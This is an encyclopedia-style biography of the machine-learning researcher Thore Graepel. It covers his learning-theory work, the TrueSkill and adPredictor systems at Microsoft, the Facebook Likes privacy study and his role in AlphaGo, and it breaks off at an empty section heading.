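# Thore Graepel: career, research and views on cooperative AI

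## Education, early research and posts held

Thore Graepel is a German machine-learning researcher who began in physics. He helped create the TrueSkill player-ranking system at Microsoft and worked at DeepMind on AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. His career is relevant to AI safety through cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can help machines, people and institutions reach jointly better outcomes. He co-wrote two papers that started the field, and in October 2025 he joined the board of its main charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF).

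The earlier dates in the table come from Graepel's website. Most of the later ones come from the London School of Economics (LSE) notice *From AlphaGo to AGI* (2026), for his public lecture on 24 November 2026.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| To 2001 | Physics student, then doctoral student in machine learning | University of Hamburg, Imperial College London, TU Berlin |
| 2001–2003 | Postdoctoral researcher | ETH Zurich; Royal Holloway, University of London |
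| 2003–2015 | Researcher; co-founder of the Online Services and Advertising group | Microsoft Research Cambridge |
| 2015–2021 | Research group lead, multi-agent learning | DeepMind |
| By February 2016 onwards | Chair of Machine Learning (part-time) | University College London (UCL) |
| Around 2020 | Board member | Partnership on AI |
| 2021 or 2022 to 2025 | Senior vice president, later Distinguished Fellow | Altos Labs |
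| 2025–2026 | Distinguished Research Scientist | Google DeepMind |
| October 2025 onwards | Trustee | CAIF |
| By July 2026 onwards | Governor | London Institute for Mathematical Sciences |

### The doctorate and PAC-Bayesian bounds

Graepel dates his doctorate to 2001. The library record for his thesis, *PAC Bayesian pattern classification with kernels*, gives the year as 2002, probably because German universities require candidates to publish the thesis after the examination. The thesis is 221 pages long, and the record lists no supervisor.

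The subject is classification, which means sorting inputs into categories after learning from labelled examples. The training examples a classifier gets wrong are easy to count, but the important measure is its error on new examples. Nobody can count that in advance, so learning theorists try to prove an upper limit on it.

Graepel's route to such a ceiling joins two traditions. Bayesian inference means holding a belief as a probability distribution and updating it by Bayes' rule as data arrive, so that each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the data. The distribution before the data is the prior, and the one after is the posterior. The other tradition, PAC learning ("probably approximately correct"), offers guarantees that hold with high probability whatever process generates the data. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian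 Process Classification*, credits the theorem that combines them to David McAllester in 1999. In a common modern form it reads:

future error ≤ training error + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ]

Here m is the number of training examples, P is the prior, Q is the learned belief, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learned belief has moved from the prior. Both errors are averages over classifiers drawn at random from Q.

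For example, with 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and a divergence of 50, the penalty is 5.4 percentage points, so a classifier with 3% training error has a future error of at most 8.4%. If the learner's divergence from its prior were ten times as large, the penalty would be 15.9 points. Once the divergence reaches about twice the number of examples, the penalty exceeds 100 points and the bound no longer limits the error.

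The theorem is appealing because its guarantee holds even if the prior is wrong. A bad prior makes the guarantee looser, because the learner has to move further from it. The theorem does require that one fix the prior before seeing the data, and that the training examples be independent draws from the same source as the future cases.

### Why support vector machines work

Ralf Herbrich, a colleague in the statistics group at TU Berlin, was Graepel's main collaborator in these years. Nine of the eleven papers up to 2001 in ML Anthology's bibliography *Graepel, Thore* carry both names. *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, their joint paper of 2000, shows the purpose of the theory in its subtitle, "Why SVMs Work".

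A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes of data with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap, or margin, on either side. A kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are, lets an SVM draw curved boundaries too. The usual explanation for why SVMs did well in practice was the wide margin, but Herbrich and Graepel thought the margin was a proxy for something else.

Their argument is geometrical. A linear classifier amounts to a direction in space, so the set of all such classifiers forms a sphere. Each training example cuts the sphere in two, with the classifiers that get the example wrong on one side. The region that survives every cut is the version space, the set of classifiers consistent with all the data. Suppose the prior spreads belief evenly over the whole sphere. If the labels contain no mistakes, Bayes' rule spreads the posterior evenly over the version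 space, and the divergence between the two comes to ln(1/p), where p is the fraction of the sphere that the version space fills. Training error is zero, and for that case the theorem has a sharper form with no square root:

future error ≤ [ ln(1/p) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m

If the surviving classifiers fill a millionth of the sphere after 1,000 examples, a classifier drawn at random from them has a future error of at most about 2.1%, with 95% confidence. The bound is low even for such a small fraction because only the fraction's logarithm enters the formula.

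*Bayesian Learning in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 1999) starts from the fact that an SVM finds the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. A wide margin means a large ball, which guarantees a large version space. But a long, thin version space can have a respectable volume while holding only a small ball, and the margin then understates how good the classifier is. On his web page *Algorithmic Luckiness*, Herbrich accordingly describes the margin as only an approximation to the volume ratio, which is the quantity that controls error. He also calls the resulting bound tight enough to use for choosing between models. He is judging his own result, but the arithmetic above makes the claim believable for problems where the version space has not shrunk too far.

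The geometry also suggested a better algorithm. If volume matters, the classifier to choose is the one at the version space's centre of mass. Graepel, Ralf Herbrich and Colin Campbell developed this idea in 2001 as Bayes point machines.

### Sparsity, compression and an early interest in Go

A second line of work reached similar guarantees by counting how many training examples a classifier needs. Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor proved bounds for classifiers that depend on only a few of their training examples, as SVMs often do, in *Generalisation Error Bounds for Sparse Linear Classifiers* (2000). If a learner would produce the same classifier without most of its training data, the unneeded examples can serve as a test set, and good performance on them is evidence that the classifier will do well on new data.

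John Shawe-Taylor worked at Royal Holloway, where Graepel later held one of his two postdoctoral posts. Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor returned to the idea in *PAC-Bayesian Compression Bounds on the Prediction Error of Learning Algorithms for Classification* (2005), which lists Graepel's address as ETH Zurich although he had moved to Microsoft two years before. The paper distinguishes learners that depend on the order and repetition of the retained examples from learners that do not. The distinction affects the bound because there are far fewer ways to choose a set of examples than an ordered list, and with fewer possibilities there is less chance that one of them fits the data by luck.

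Graepel was still working on learning theory in 2021, when he and Herbrich posted *A PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Distance-Based Classifiers*. The paper studies the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a new case by a vote among the most similar stored ones. It treats the rule as a kernel classifier with an infinitely narrow kernel and derives an error bound that depends on how many stored examples are redundant.

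The thesis subtitle ends with "an application to the game of go". Go was then an obvious place to try pattern classification, since strong players recognise good shapes on the board and there are too many possible continuations for brute-force search. Graepel was therefore working on computer Go about fourteen years before he joined DeepMind. Two more papers with Go in the title, from 2004 and 2006, date from his time at Microsoft.

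### Microsoft, DeepMind and UCL

Graepel joined Microsoft Research in Cambridge in 2003. He co-founded its Online Services and Advertising group and worked on TrueSkill and on predicting clicks on adverts, which both applied Bayesian inference at very large scale.

He moved to DeepMind in 2015, where he led the multi-agent research team, according to CogX's conference biography, *Thore Graepel*. On his website he describes the move as a return to his "original passion of understanding and creating intelligent systems". He also changed methods, to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward, with no labelled examples to copy. In multi-agent learning, several learning systems share an environment and affect each other's results, so an action that worked before may fail later because the other systems have learned too. One condition of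 his early theorems, that future cases come from the same source as past ones, therefore no longer holds.

The UCL chair overlaps with almost all his later posts. UCL ELLIS's listing for the seminar *DeepMind's Quest for Artificial General Intelligence* gives both DeepMind and UCL as his affiliations on 19 February 2016. Some biographies from his years at Altos Labs refer to the chair in the past tense, so he may have stepped back from it for a time, but LSE lists it as a current part-time post.

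Around 2020 he also sat on the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where companies and civil-society groups work on responsible practice. According to the Partnership, he belonged to a group inside DeepMind that reviewed research proposals for their possible downstream effects. That is the earliest post on his record explicitly linked to the social consequences of AI.

### Altos Labs

Altos Labs is a biotechnology company that works on "cellular rejuvenation programming", based on the premise that a cell's age is partly reversible. Hal Barron, then the incoming chief executive, cited research by Shinya Yamanaka, a Nobel laureate who advises the company, and by others as evidence that cells can reset their epigenetic clocks (patterns of chemical marks on DNA that shift with age) and clear damage from stress. Altos hopes to turn this into treatments that reverse disease. Buntz (2022)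 reported in *Biotech Altos Labs emerges with $3B in funding* that the company launched publicly in January 2022 with $3 billion.

At its launch, the company had three Institutes of Science, in the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego and Cambridge in England, and an Institute of Medicine to develop therapies from their findings. Graepel worked across all of them as global head of computational science, artificial intelligence and machine learning. He said he joined to work with leading biologists on using machine learning to understand and control biological processes. His move from games to biology had some connection to his earlier interests, as his website had already listed the cells in our bodies first among its examples of interacting agents.

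Sources disagree on whether he started at Altos Labs in 2021 or 2022. LSE lists his first period at DeepMind as ending in 2021. In its launch announcement, dated 19 January, Altos Labs (2022) described his DeepMind job in the past tense and wrote that he "will serve" at Altos. He most likely left DeepMind late in 2021, and Altos announced his appointment shortly afterwards.

The Org's staff directory entry, *Thore Graepel*, lists him as senior vice president and head of the computational side at Altos Labs. In a later, undated notice, Altos announced a new Institute of Computation, with the computational biologist Hana El-Samad as its director, and named Graepel a Distinguished Fellow across the organisation. *From Alpha Go to Altos* (2025), Pi Capital's notice for one of his talks, contrasts this new role with the "executive role" in which he joined. He seems to have handed over managing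 the department and stayed on as a senior scientist. Altos has given no reason for the change.

There is little published research from these years. ML Anthology lists one biological paper among its sixty entries for him: *PerturBench*, a 2024 workshop paper that appeared in expanded form at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It presents a benchmark for models of cellular perturbation, which try to predict how a cell will respond to an intervention such as switching off a gene or adding a drug. Graepel is the last of ten authors on the 2025 version, a position that usually goes to the senior member of a team. The list covers machine-learning venues, so it could omit a paper in a biology journal, and companies in this business also leave much of their research unpublished.

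### Return to Google DeepMind and present position

Graepel returned to Google DeepMind in 2025, probably in the autumn. Pi Capital still listed him as an Altos fellow for a talk on 15 October, but on 30 October Norman and Hammond (2025) wrote for CAIF, in *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*, that he had "recently returned" to lead a team on post-AGI futures. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human-level ability across cognitive tasks.

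Graepel had probably left Google DeepMind by late November 2026, but neither he nor the company appears to have announced a departure. LSESU, the LSE students' union, advertised him as "Distinguished Researcher in AGI Futures at Google DeepMind" for an event on 17 March 2026. His profile as a governor of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences (LIMS, *Thore Graepel*) gave the same title in July. But LSE's biography for the November lecture describes both his periods at DeepMind in the past tense and gives his current focus as "building rigorous AI reasoning systems for robotics and other critical applications", without naming an employer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still listed him among its fourteen authors in a revision of 11 November, but the report was first posted in June, so this is weak evidence that he still worked at DeepMind in November.

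## Player ranking, advert clicks and Facebook Likes at Microsoft Research

At Microsoft, Graepel moved from proving theorems about Bayesian learning to building services that used it. He is best known there for three projects. Two of them, the TrueSkill ranking system and the click predictor for Bing's adverts, use nearly the same mathematics. The third, a study of what Facebook Likes reveal about people, uses ordinary regression and is important mainly for its implications for privacy.

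### How TrueSkill rates a player

Games are more fun against opponents of similar skill, so an online gaming service has to estimate skill from few results. Since the 1960s, chess has used Arpad Elo's rating system, which gives each player a single number and moves it up or down after every game. A rating based on fewer than about 20 games counts as provisional, and the system has no built-in way to handle teams or games with more than two sides.

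*TrueSkill*, a 2006 NeurIPS paper by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, replaced the single number for a player's skill with a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). The curve's mean, μ, is the best estimate of the player's skill, and its standard deviation, σ, is the uncertainty about that estimate. Mark Glickman's Glicko system for chess already did this. TrueSkill's main advance was to extend the approach to teams and to games with more than two sides.

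The model assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game. Each performance is a random draw from a second bell curve, centred on the player's true skill and with spread β, and the player with the higher performance wins. If two players' skills differ by β, the stronger one wins about 76% of the time.

After a game, Bayes' rule gives the new belief about each player. The exact answer is no longer a bell curve, so the algorithm substitutes the bell curve with the same mean and variance, which then serves as the prior for the next game. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2007), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, write out the resulting rules for two players. Without draws, and with W for the winner and L for the loser, they are:

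c² = 2β² + σ_W² + σ_L²

t = (μ_W − μ_L) / c

μ_W rises by (σ_W² / c) · v(t), and μ_L falls by (σ_L² / c) · v(t)

each σ² shrinks by the factor 1 − (σ² / c²) · w(t)

Here v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t) and w(t) = v(t)·(v(t) + t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ is the area under it to the left of t. The value of v is larger the more surprising the result. It is 0.80 when the two means are equal (t = 0), 0.06 when a strong favourite wins (t = 2) and 2.37 when the same favourite loses (t = −2).

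Take two new players on Microsoft's Xbox Live service, where everyone starts at μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, with β = 25/6:

1. Each player's variance is σ² = 69.4, and 2β² = 34.7, so c² = 34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6 and c = 13.18.
2. The means are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637.
3. Each mean moves by 69.4 / 13.18 × 0.798 = 4.2 points. The winner goes to 29.2 and the loser to 20.8.
4. Each variance shrinks by the factor 1 − 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.745, so both uncertainties fall from 8.3 to 7.2.

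Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ, a deliberately cautious figure that the player's real skill almost certainly exceeds. Both players start at 0, and after the game the winner has 7.6 and the loser −0.8.

A player's mean changes more after a game when their skill is more uncertain. Suppose the newcomer had instead beaten an established player with the same mean of 25 but an uncertainty of only 1.5. The newcomer's mean would rise by 5.4 points, while the established player's would drop by less than 0.2. Under Elo, the winner normally gains exactly as many points as the loser loses.

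### Teams, draws and matchmaking

A team's performance in the model is the sum of its members' performances. When a team wins, the algorithm raises each member's estimated skill in proportion to the variance of that estimate, so the most uncertain estimates change most. With three or more teams, it compares each team with the next in the finishing order and repeats the comparisons until the estimates converge.

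A game is a draw if the two players' performances differ by no more than a margin ε. The designers set ε from the share of games that end in draws. If one in ten games between two equal players were drawn, ε would be about 0.74 points on the Xbox scale. A draw moves the two players' means closer together.

Herbrich and colleagues also used the model to choose opponents, scoring each possible match by its chance of a draw relative to the highest possible chance. Two newcomers score only 0.45, because one may be far better than the other. A newcomer against the veteran above scores 0.57, and two such veterans with equal means score 0.94. A service that follows the score will therefore tend to match beginners with players whose skill is known to be average. These games are also informative because their results are hard to predict.

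### The test on Halo 2

Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of results from the beta version of the shooter Halo 2. Both systems predicted the finishing order before each game, and the researchers counted the share of teams placed in the wrong order. They pointed out that no system can do better than 50% on this measure if the players are perfectly matched. They therefore added a second test, in which each system predicted the 20% of games that the other had rated closest. If a system is good at identifying close games, the other should make many errors on the games it picks.

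| Type of game | Elo error, all games | TrueSkill error, all games | Elo error on TrueSkill's picks | TrueSkill error on Elo's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight players, free for all | 32.14% | 30.82% | 38.30% | 35.64% |
| Four against four | 34.92% | 35.23% | 42.55% | 37.17% |
| One against one | 33.24% | 32.44% | 40.57% | 30.83% |
| Eight against eight | 39.49% | 38.15% | 44.12% | 29.94% |

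Over all games, TrueSkill and Elo are close, with TrueSkill about a point ahead in three modes and slightly behind in the fourth. The challenge, which tests what a matchmaker needs, gave a much clearer result. In team games, though, TrueSkill was compared with a makeshift version of Elo that averaged a player's imagined one-against-one games with everyone else. The one-against-one row is therefore the fairest comparison, and it shows a gap of almost ten points in the challenge.

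A further test checked whether the games TrueSkill rated as closest ended in draws more often. TrueSkill did poorly on this test in the four-against-four games. Most of those games were capture-the-flag, and Herbrich and colleagues suspected that a team's strength there is not the sum of its members' skills.

Microsoft built TrueSkill into Xbox Live for the Xbox 360, where it soon processed hundreds of thousands of games a day. To protect a good rating, some players stopped playing, chose weak opponents or cheated.

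### The model's limits and its successors

An early version assumed that skill never changes. In *Allowing the skills to vary*, Winn describes how some beta testers' ratings got stuck at low values even as the players improved. The fix was to add a little uncertainty before every game, so that old results gradually count for less.

The finished system kept the other limits. It uses only the final standings, so a narrow win counts as much as a rout. Microsoft Research acknowledges on its TrueSkill page that the system cannot distinguish the skills of two friends who always play on the same team, and that a player whose teammates quit loses as many points as the quitters. Skill also takes longer to measure in team games, because one result has to inform the ratings of everyone who took part. Microsoft estimates that finding a player's skill level takes at least 3 games per player in eight-player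 free-for-alls and at least 91 in games between two teams of eight.

*TrueSkill Through Time*, which Graepel co-wrote, corrected two faults in how TrueSkill learns from past games. The original system processes games one after another, so its ratings depend on the order in which it takes games from the same period. It also passes information only forwards, so if a player beats an unknown opponent who later proves to be very strong, the player's rating from that time is not raised. Dangauthier and colleagues fixed both faults by passing over the whole history repeatedly, forwards and backwards, and removing each game's earlier effect before adding the new one so that no game was counted twice.

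Graepel and his colleagues ran the ranking model on 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006, in under ten minutes on an ordinary PC of the day. Top players' estimated skill rose noticeably from the 1980s on, and Garry Kasparov's was the highest. A version that gave each player a personal draw margin fitted the data even better, assigning roughly 9% more probability to a typical result. Comparing eras is still risky because, if two rivals learn the same new idea and play only each other, their results do not show that both have improved.

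*Score-based Bayesian Skill Learning* (2012), which Graepel wrote with Shengbo Guo, Scott Sanner and Wray Buntine, extended TrueSkill to learn from the points each side scored, with separate skills for offence and defence.

Graepel was not an author of *TrueSkill 2* (2018), in which Tom Minka and others at Microsoft added players' experience, kill counts, tendency to quit, squad membership and skill in other game modes. The new system predicted 68% of past Halo 5 results correctly, against 52% for the original. Good matchmaking makes results hard to predict, which helps explain why the original did little better than chance. On another shooter, Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, an analysis cited in *Skill Issues* (2024) found 62% for the original. The gap between the two systems on the same games is therefore better evidence than the original's score alone. Microsoft had earlier argued against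 using kill counts because players would chase kills and neglect the team's goal. Minka and his colleagues accepted that risk so that the system could learn a new player's skill faster.

Some criticisms of TrueSkill still stand. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) faults it for being complex and for having no proven running time and no proof that players cannot gain by losing on purpose. It adds that TrueSkill's bell curves give unusual results a lot of influence. A 2026 paper listed in Herbrich's *Publications* addresses this last problem by letting the noise vary between matches and between players. Outside games, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the original TrueSkill as a way to rank AI models, with σ showing which models need more testing.

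### Predicting clicks on Bing's adverts

A search engine usually earns money from an advert only when somebody clicks on it, so it ranks adverts by the bid multiplied by the estimated probability of a click. *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which one advertiser bids $1 per click with a 10% chance of a click, and another bids $2 with a 4% chance. The first advert is worth 10 cents per showing and the second 8 cents, so the lower bid wins. The winner pays just enough to keep its place, which is 8 cents divided by 10%, or 80 cents a click. If the system had estimated the second advert's chance at 6%, that advert would have won. Prediction errors can therefore change which adverts appear and what the advertisers pay.

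Microsoft held an internal competition for a better predictor of advert clicks. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010) report in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising in Microsoft's Bing* that their algorithm, adPredictor, tied for first place in one round and won the next. It replaced Bing's existing predictor in the summer of 2009 and eventually handled all of the search engine's sponsored results, tens of millions of adverts an hour. By 2010 it also served Yahoo, whose search adverts Microsoft had taken over.

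The method is Bayesian probit regression. The system describes each showing of an advert, called an impression, by a set of features, such as the advert's identity, its position on the page and how closely the query matches the advertiser's keyword. Every possible value of every feature has a weight, and each weight is a bell curve with its own mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². To make a prediction, the system adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a probability:

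P(click) = Φ( Σμᵢ / √(β² + Σσᵢ²) )

After the impression, it updates the weights it used, whether or not the user clicked. The update rule has the same form as TrueSkill's, as if the sum of the weights were playing a match against zero and won if the user clicked. The most uncertain weights again change the most. If a new advert in the top position gets a click, that advert's weight changes much more than the weight for the top position, which hardly moves because it has already been estimated from an enormous number of impressions.

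Uncertainty about the weights also moves the predicted click rate towards 50%. With β = 1 and a summed mean of −2, the prediction is 2.3% if the weights are known exactly, and 7.9% if their variances add up to 1. Since real click rates are far below 50%, this raises the predictions for unfamiliar adverts.

That helps with a problem specific to this job. The predictor determines which adverts appear, and therefore what data it later learns from. An advert that gets few clicks early on by chance may never appear again, so nobody finds out that people would have liked it. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues compare an advert with 3 clicks from 12 impressions and one with 30 from 100. The second has the better average, 30% against 25%. But starting from no opinion about either, there is still roughly a 40% chance that the first is better, so showing it a few more times is worth the small expected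 loss. A predictor that reports only the averages doesn't show this. The problem persisted with later deep-learning click predictors, which Du, Gao and colleagues at Alibaba describe in *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) as accurate but liable to explore too little.

In a published comparison, the team tested adPredictor against naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every feature as independent evidence. Advert features overlap a great deal (an advertiser, its account and its campaign often carry the same information), so naive Bayes counts the same evidence several times and gets the probabilities wrong. adPredictor mostly avoids this by adjusting all the active weights together. The researchers then corrected both methods' probabilities with a standard rescaling. Rescaling can fix the level of the predictions but cannot improve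 their order, so adPredictor's remaining advantage was in ranking likely clicks above unlikely ones.

Naive Bayes is a weak baseline, so the win in the company's own competition is probably stronger evidence, although the paper names no rivals and gives no margins. Graepel and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy on stored data is only a proxy for how the whole advertising system performs. *Predictive Model Performance*, by Yi, Chen and colleagues, later confirmed this on Bing data, where they often saw large gaps between offline scores and live results.

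### What Facebook Likes reveal

Graepel's study with Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell of the University of Cambridge reached far more people than his technical papers. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) examined how much one can infer about a person from the Facebook pages they have "Liked". Graepel helped design the research and analyse the data.

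The sample was 58,466 American volunteers who had used myPersonality, a Facebook app run by Stillwell that offered psychological tests. Their average age was about 26, and 62% were women. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever a person had Liked something. They compressed this table, which was nearly all zeros, into 100 numbers per person using singular-value decomposition, which finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. They then used simple regressions to predict traits from those numbers, and always tested a model on people they had left out when fitting it.

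| Trait | Score for ranking a pair |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight, men | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight, women | 75% |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65–73% |
| Parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 60% |

These percentages are values of the area under the curve (AUC). If one gay man and one straight man are picked at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not mean that the model labels 88% of men correctly.

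The difference is large when a group is small. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, so calling every man straight would be right almost 96% of the time without identifying any gay men. Suppose the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in the two groups, and the cut-off gives the same error rate in both. Out of 1,000 men, the model would flag about 34 of the 43 gay men and about 194 straight men, so about 85% of the flagged men would be straight. Kosinski and colleagues defined the measure properly in the body of the paper, but their abstract uses the phrase "in 88% of cases", and later writers have repeated it in the wrong sense. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, for example, reports that Likes predict sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases".

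For traits measured on a scale, the study reports correlations between predicted and actual values. The correlation was highest for age, at 0.75. It was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life. Kosinski and colleagues point out that 0.43 is close to 0.50, the correlation between people's Openness scores when they take the same questionnaire twice. But 0.50 is a low standard because the questionnaire was short, and a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between people. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that a later meta-analysis of personality and digital traces found correlations of similar size, between 0.29 and 0.40.

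The predictions relied mostly on Likes for popular pages, each only weakly linked to a trait. Obvious clues were rare. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay group. Liking curly fries on Facebook was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the link had no obvious explanation.

People may therefore be unable to keep something private by staying silent about it or avoiding pages that give it away. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or even friends could run such predictions on large numbers of people without their consent or knowledge, and that even a wrong prediction could endanger someone's freedom or life. At the time, Likes were public by default. They hoped that users would get more transparency and control over their data, but also described benefits, including adverts matched to a person's personality.

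I would take the warning more seriously than the headline accuracy, and the weak performance on individuals is part of the reason.

In the example above, 194 of the men would get a false label, which can hurt a person as much as a true one.

Graepel writes on his website that the work became "the subject of intense discussion among privacy experts and the general public". Later research supports the concern that the problem goes beyond Likes. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study that applied models trained on Likes to people's search queries and predicted their age, gender, religion and politics. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (2019), Matz, Menges and colleagues, including Stillwell, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43.

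The debate intensified in 2018, when journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The data came from a different app, built by another Cambridge academic, Aleksandr Kogan, not from the 2013 study.

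## AlphaGo and learning among many agents at DeepMind

Nine years before he joined DeepMind, Graepel helped build a program that predicted a professional Go player's next move. AlphaGo's training began with the same task. Most of his later research at DeepMind was about groups of learning agents, including agents whose interests only partly conflicted.

### Predicting expert moves from patterns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Brute-force search is infeasible because a player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. In *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (2006), Stern, Herbrich and Graepel used 181,000 professional games to try to learn the value of the shapes that stones form.

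A pattern in their system is an exact arrangement of stones around an empty point where someone might play. The patterns came in 14 sizes, from a few points to the whole board, and each also included some tactical facts, such as whether the move rescued stones from immediate capture. The program kept only patterns that experts had played at least twice, which left 12 million.

The researchers ranked the patterns using the idea behind TrueSkill, treating each expert move as a contest that the chosen pattern had won against all the others available on the board. A much simpler model, which counted how often experts played a pattern when they had the chance, ranked moves about as well, but the full model also gave proper probabilities.

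In 4,400 games that the program had not seen, its first choice matched the expert's move 34% of the time, and its top five choices included that move 66% of the time. It did best in the first 30 moves, where it could often match the whole board to a standard opening. Later in the game only small patterns matched, and accuracy fell. Go players who tried the program put it at 10 to 15 kyu, a modest amateur level, because it could not read ahead in a fight. In *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go*, Coulom (2007) soon reached 34.9% with only 652 training games by rating the features of a pattern separately and combining the ratings, so this level of accuracy did not require millions of exact patterns.

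*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo's policy network, its equivalent of the 2006 program, predicted 57.0% of human moves, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2006 program's 34%, because the 2006 test used professional games and AlphaGo's used games from an online server. The network still had a clear advantage in design, because it processed the whole board through 13 layers and could generalise to unfamiliar positions, whereas the 2006 program needed an exact match. The 2016 paper cites the 2006 paper among the work that AlphaGo's first stage built on.

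### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo's developers trained its networks in three stages and then combined them in a search:

1. They trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human games. For any position, it gives a probability for every legal move.
2. They improved a copy of this network through self-play, which means training a system by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself. Reinforcement learning made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
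3. The improved network played 30 million games against itself. The developers took one position from each game and trained a second network, the value network, to estimate who would win from there.
4. During a real game, AlphaGo used the networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulating them many times and concentrates on the promising ones.

The developers took only one position per game to stop the value network from memorising results. It had done so when they trained it on complete human games, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share one winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. With one position per self-play game, the errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

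At each point in a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. A move with a 40% probability that the search has tried nine times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a 4% probability. The search therefore starts with moves a human expert would consider, but it can still try less obvious ones.

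When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo scores it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, v, and a fast playout to the end of the game gives a result, z. The position's score is

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

An equal mix (λ = 0.5) worked best, winning at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two. After the search, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

AlphaGo's playouts needed a very fast way to pick moves, so they used a simple formula based on small stone patterns. The formula matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to pick a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. It was the part of AlphaGo most like the 2006 predictor.

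AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Games played by the stronger network were better for training the value network, though.

### Results against programs and people

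On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs, when Crazy Stone got four free moves at the start. In October 2015 a larger version, running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 without a handicap.

Fan was ranked 2 dan, near the bottom of the professional scale, so Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, was a much harder test. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, according to the University of Alberta's timeline of computer Go. Lee lost the first three games and won the fourth, in which he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's at move 78. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) reports that David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the next day's sightseeing and the team looked for bugs.

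Human games had helped AlphaGo get started, but AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from only the rules and self-play. Scientific American reported that it won all 100 games against its predecessor. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well as Go.

### Graepel's part in AlphaGo

The 2016 paper has 20 authors. Its contribution statement lists Graepel among the eight people who designed and implemented the search, the six who managed or advised the project, and the four who wrote the paper. He is not among the twelve who designed and trained the neural networks. His earlier Go research had mostly concerned patterns and prediction, but he also knew about search, having co-written papers on game trees in 2007 and 2010 that are listed in ML Anthology.

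Silver is the only person named in every category, and Communications of the ACM's *Playing With, and Against, Computers* credits him with developing the algorithm. Graepel writes on his website that he "contributed to creating AlphaGo". LSE also describes him as a contributor, as do Norman and Hammond, but LIMS writes that he "co-created" it. In March 2026 he discussed AlphaGo's legacy on Google DeepMind's podcast with the presenter Hannah Fry and Pushmeet Kohli, the company's vice president for science. The podcast billed him as a member of the AlphaGo team.

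Some biographies call Graepel a co-inventor of AlphaGo, which is fair if it means that he was one of a sizeable group and had an important role in the search. The record does not support calling him AlphaGo's inventor or leader. He also co-wrote the main AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, which had 17 and 13 authors.

### Why he studies many agents

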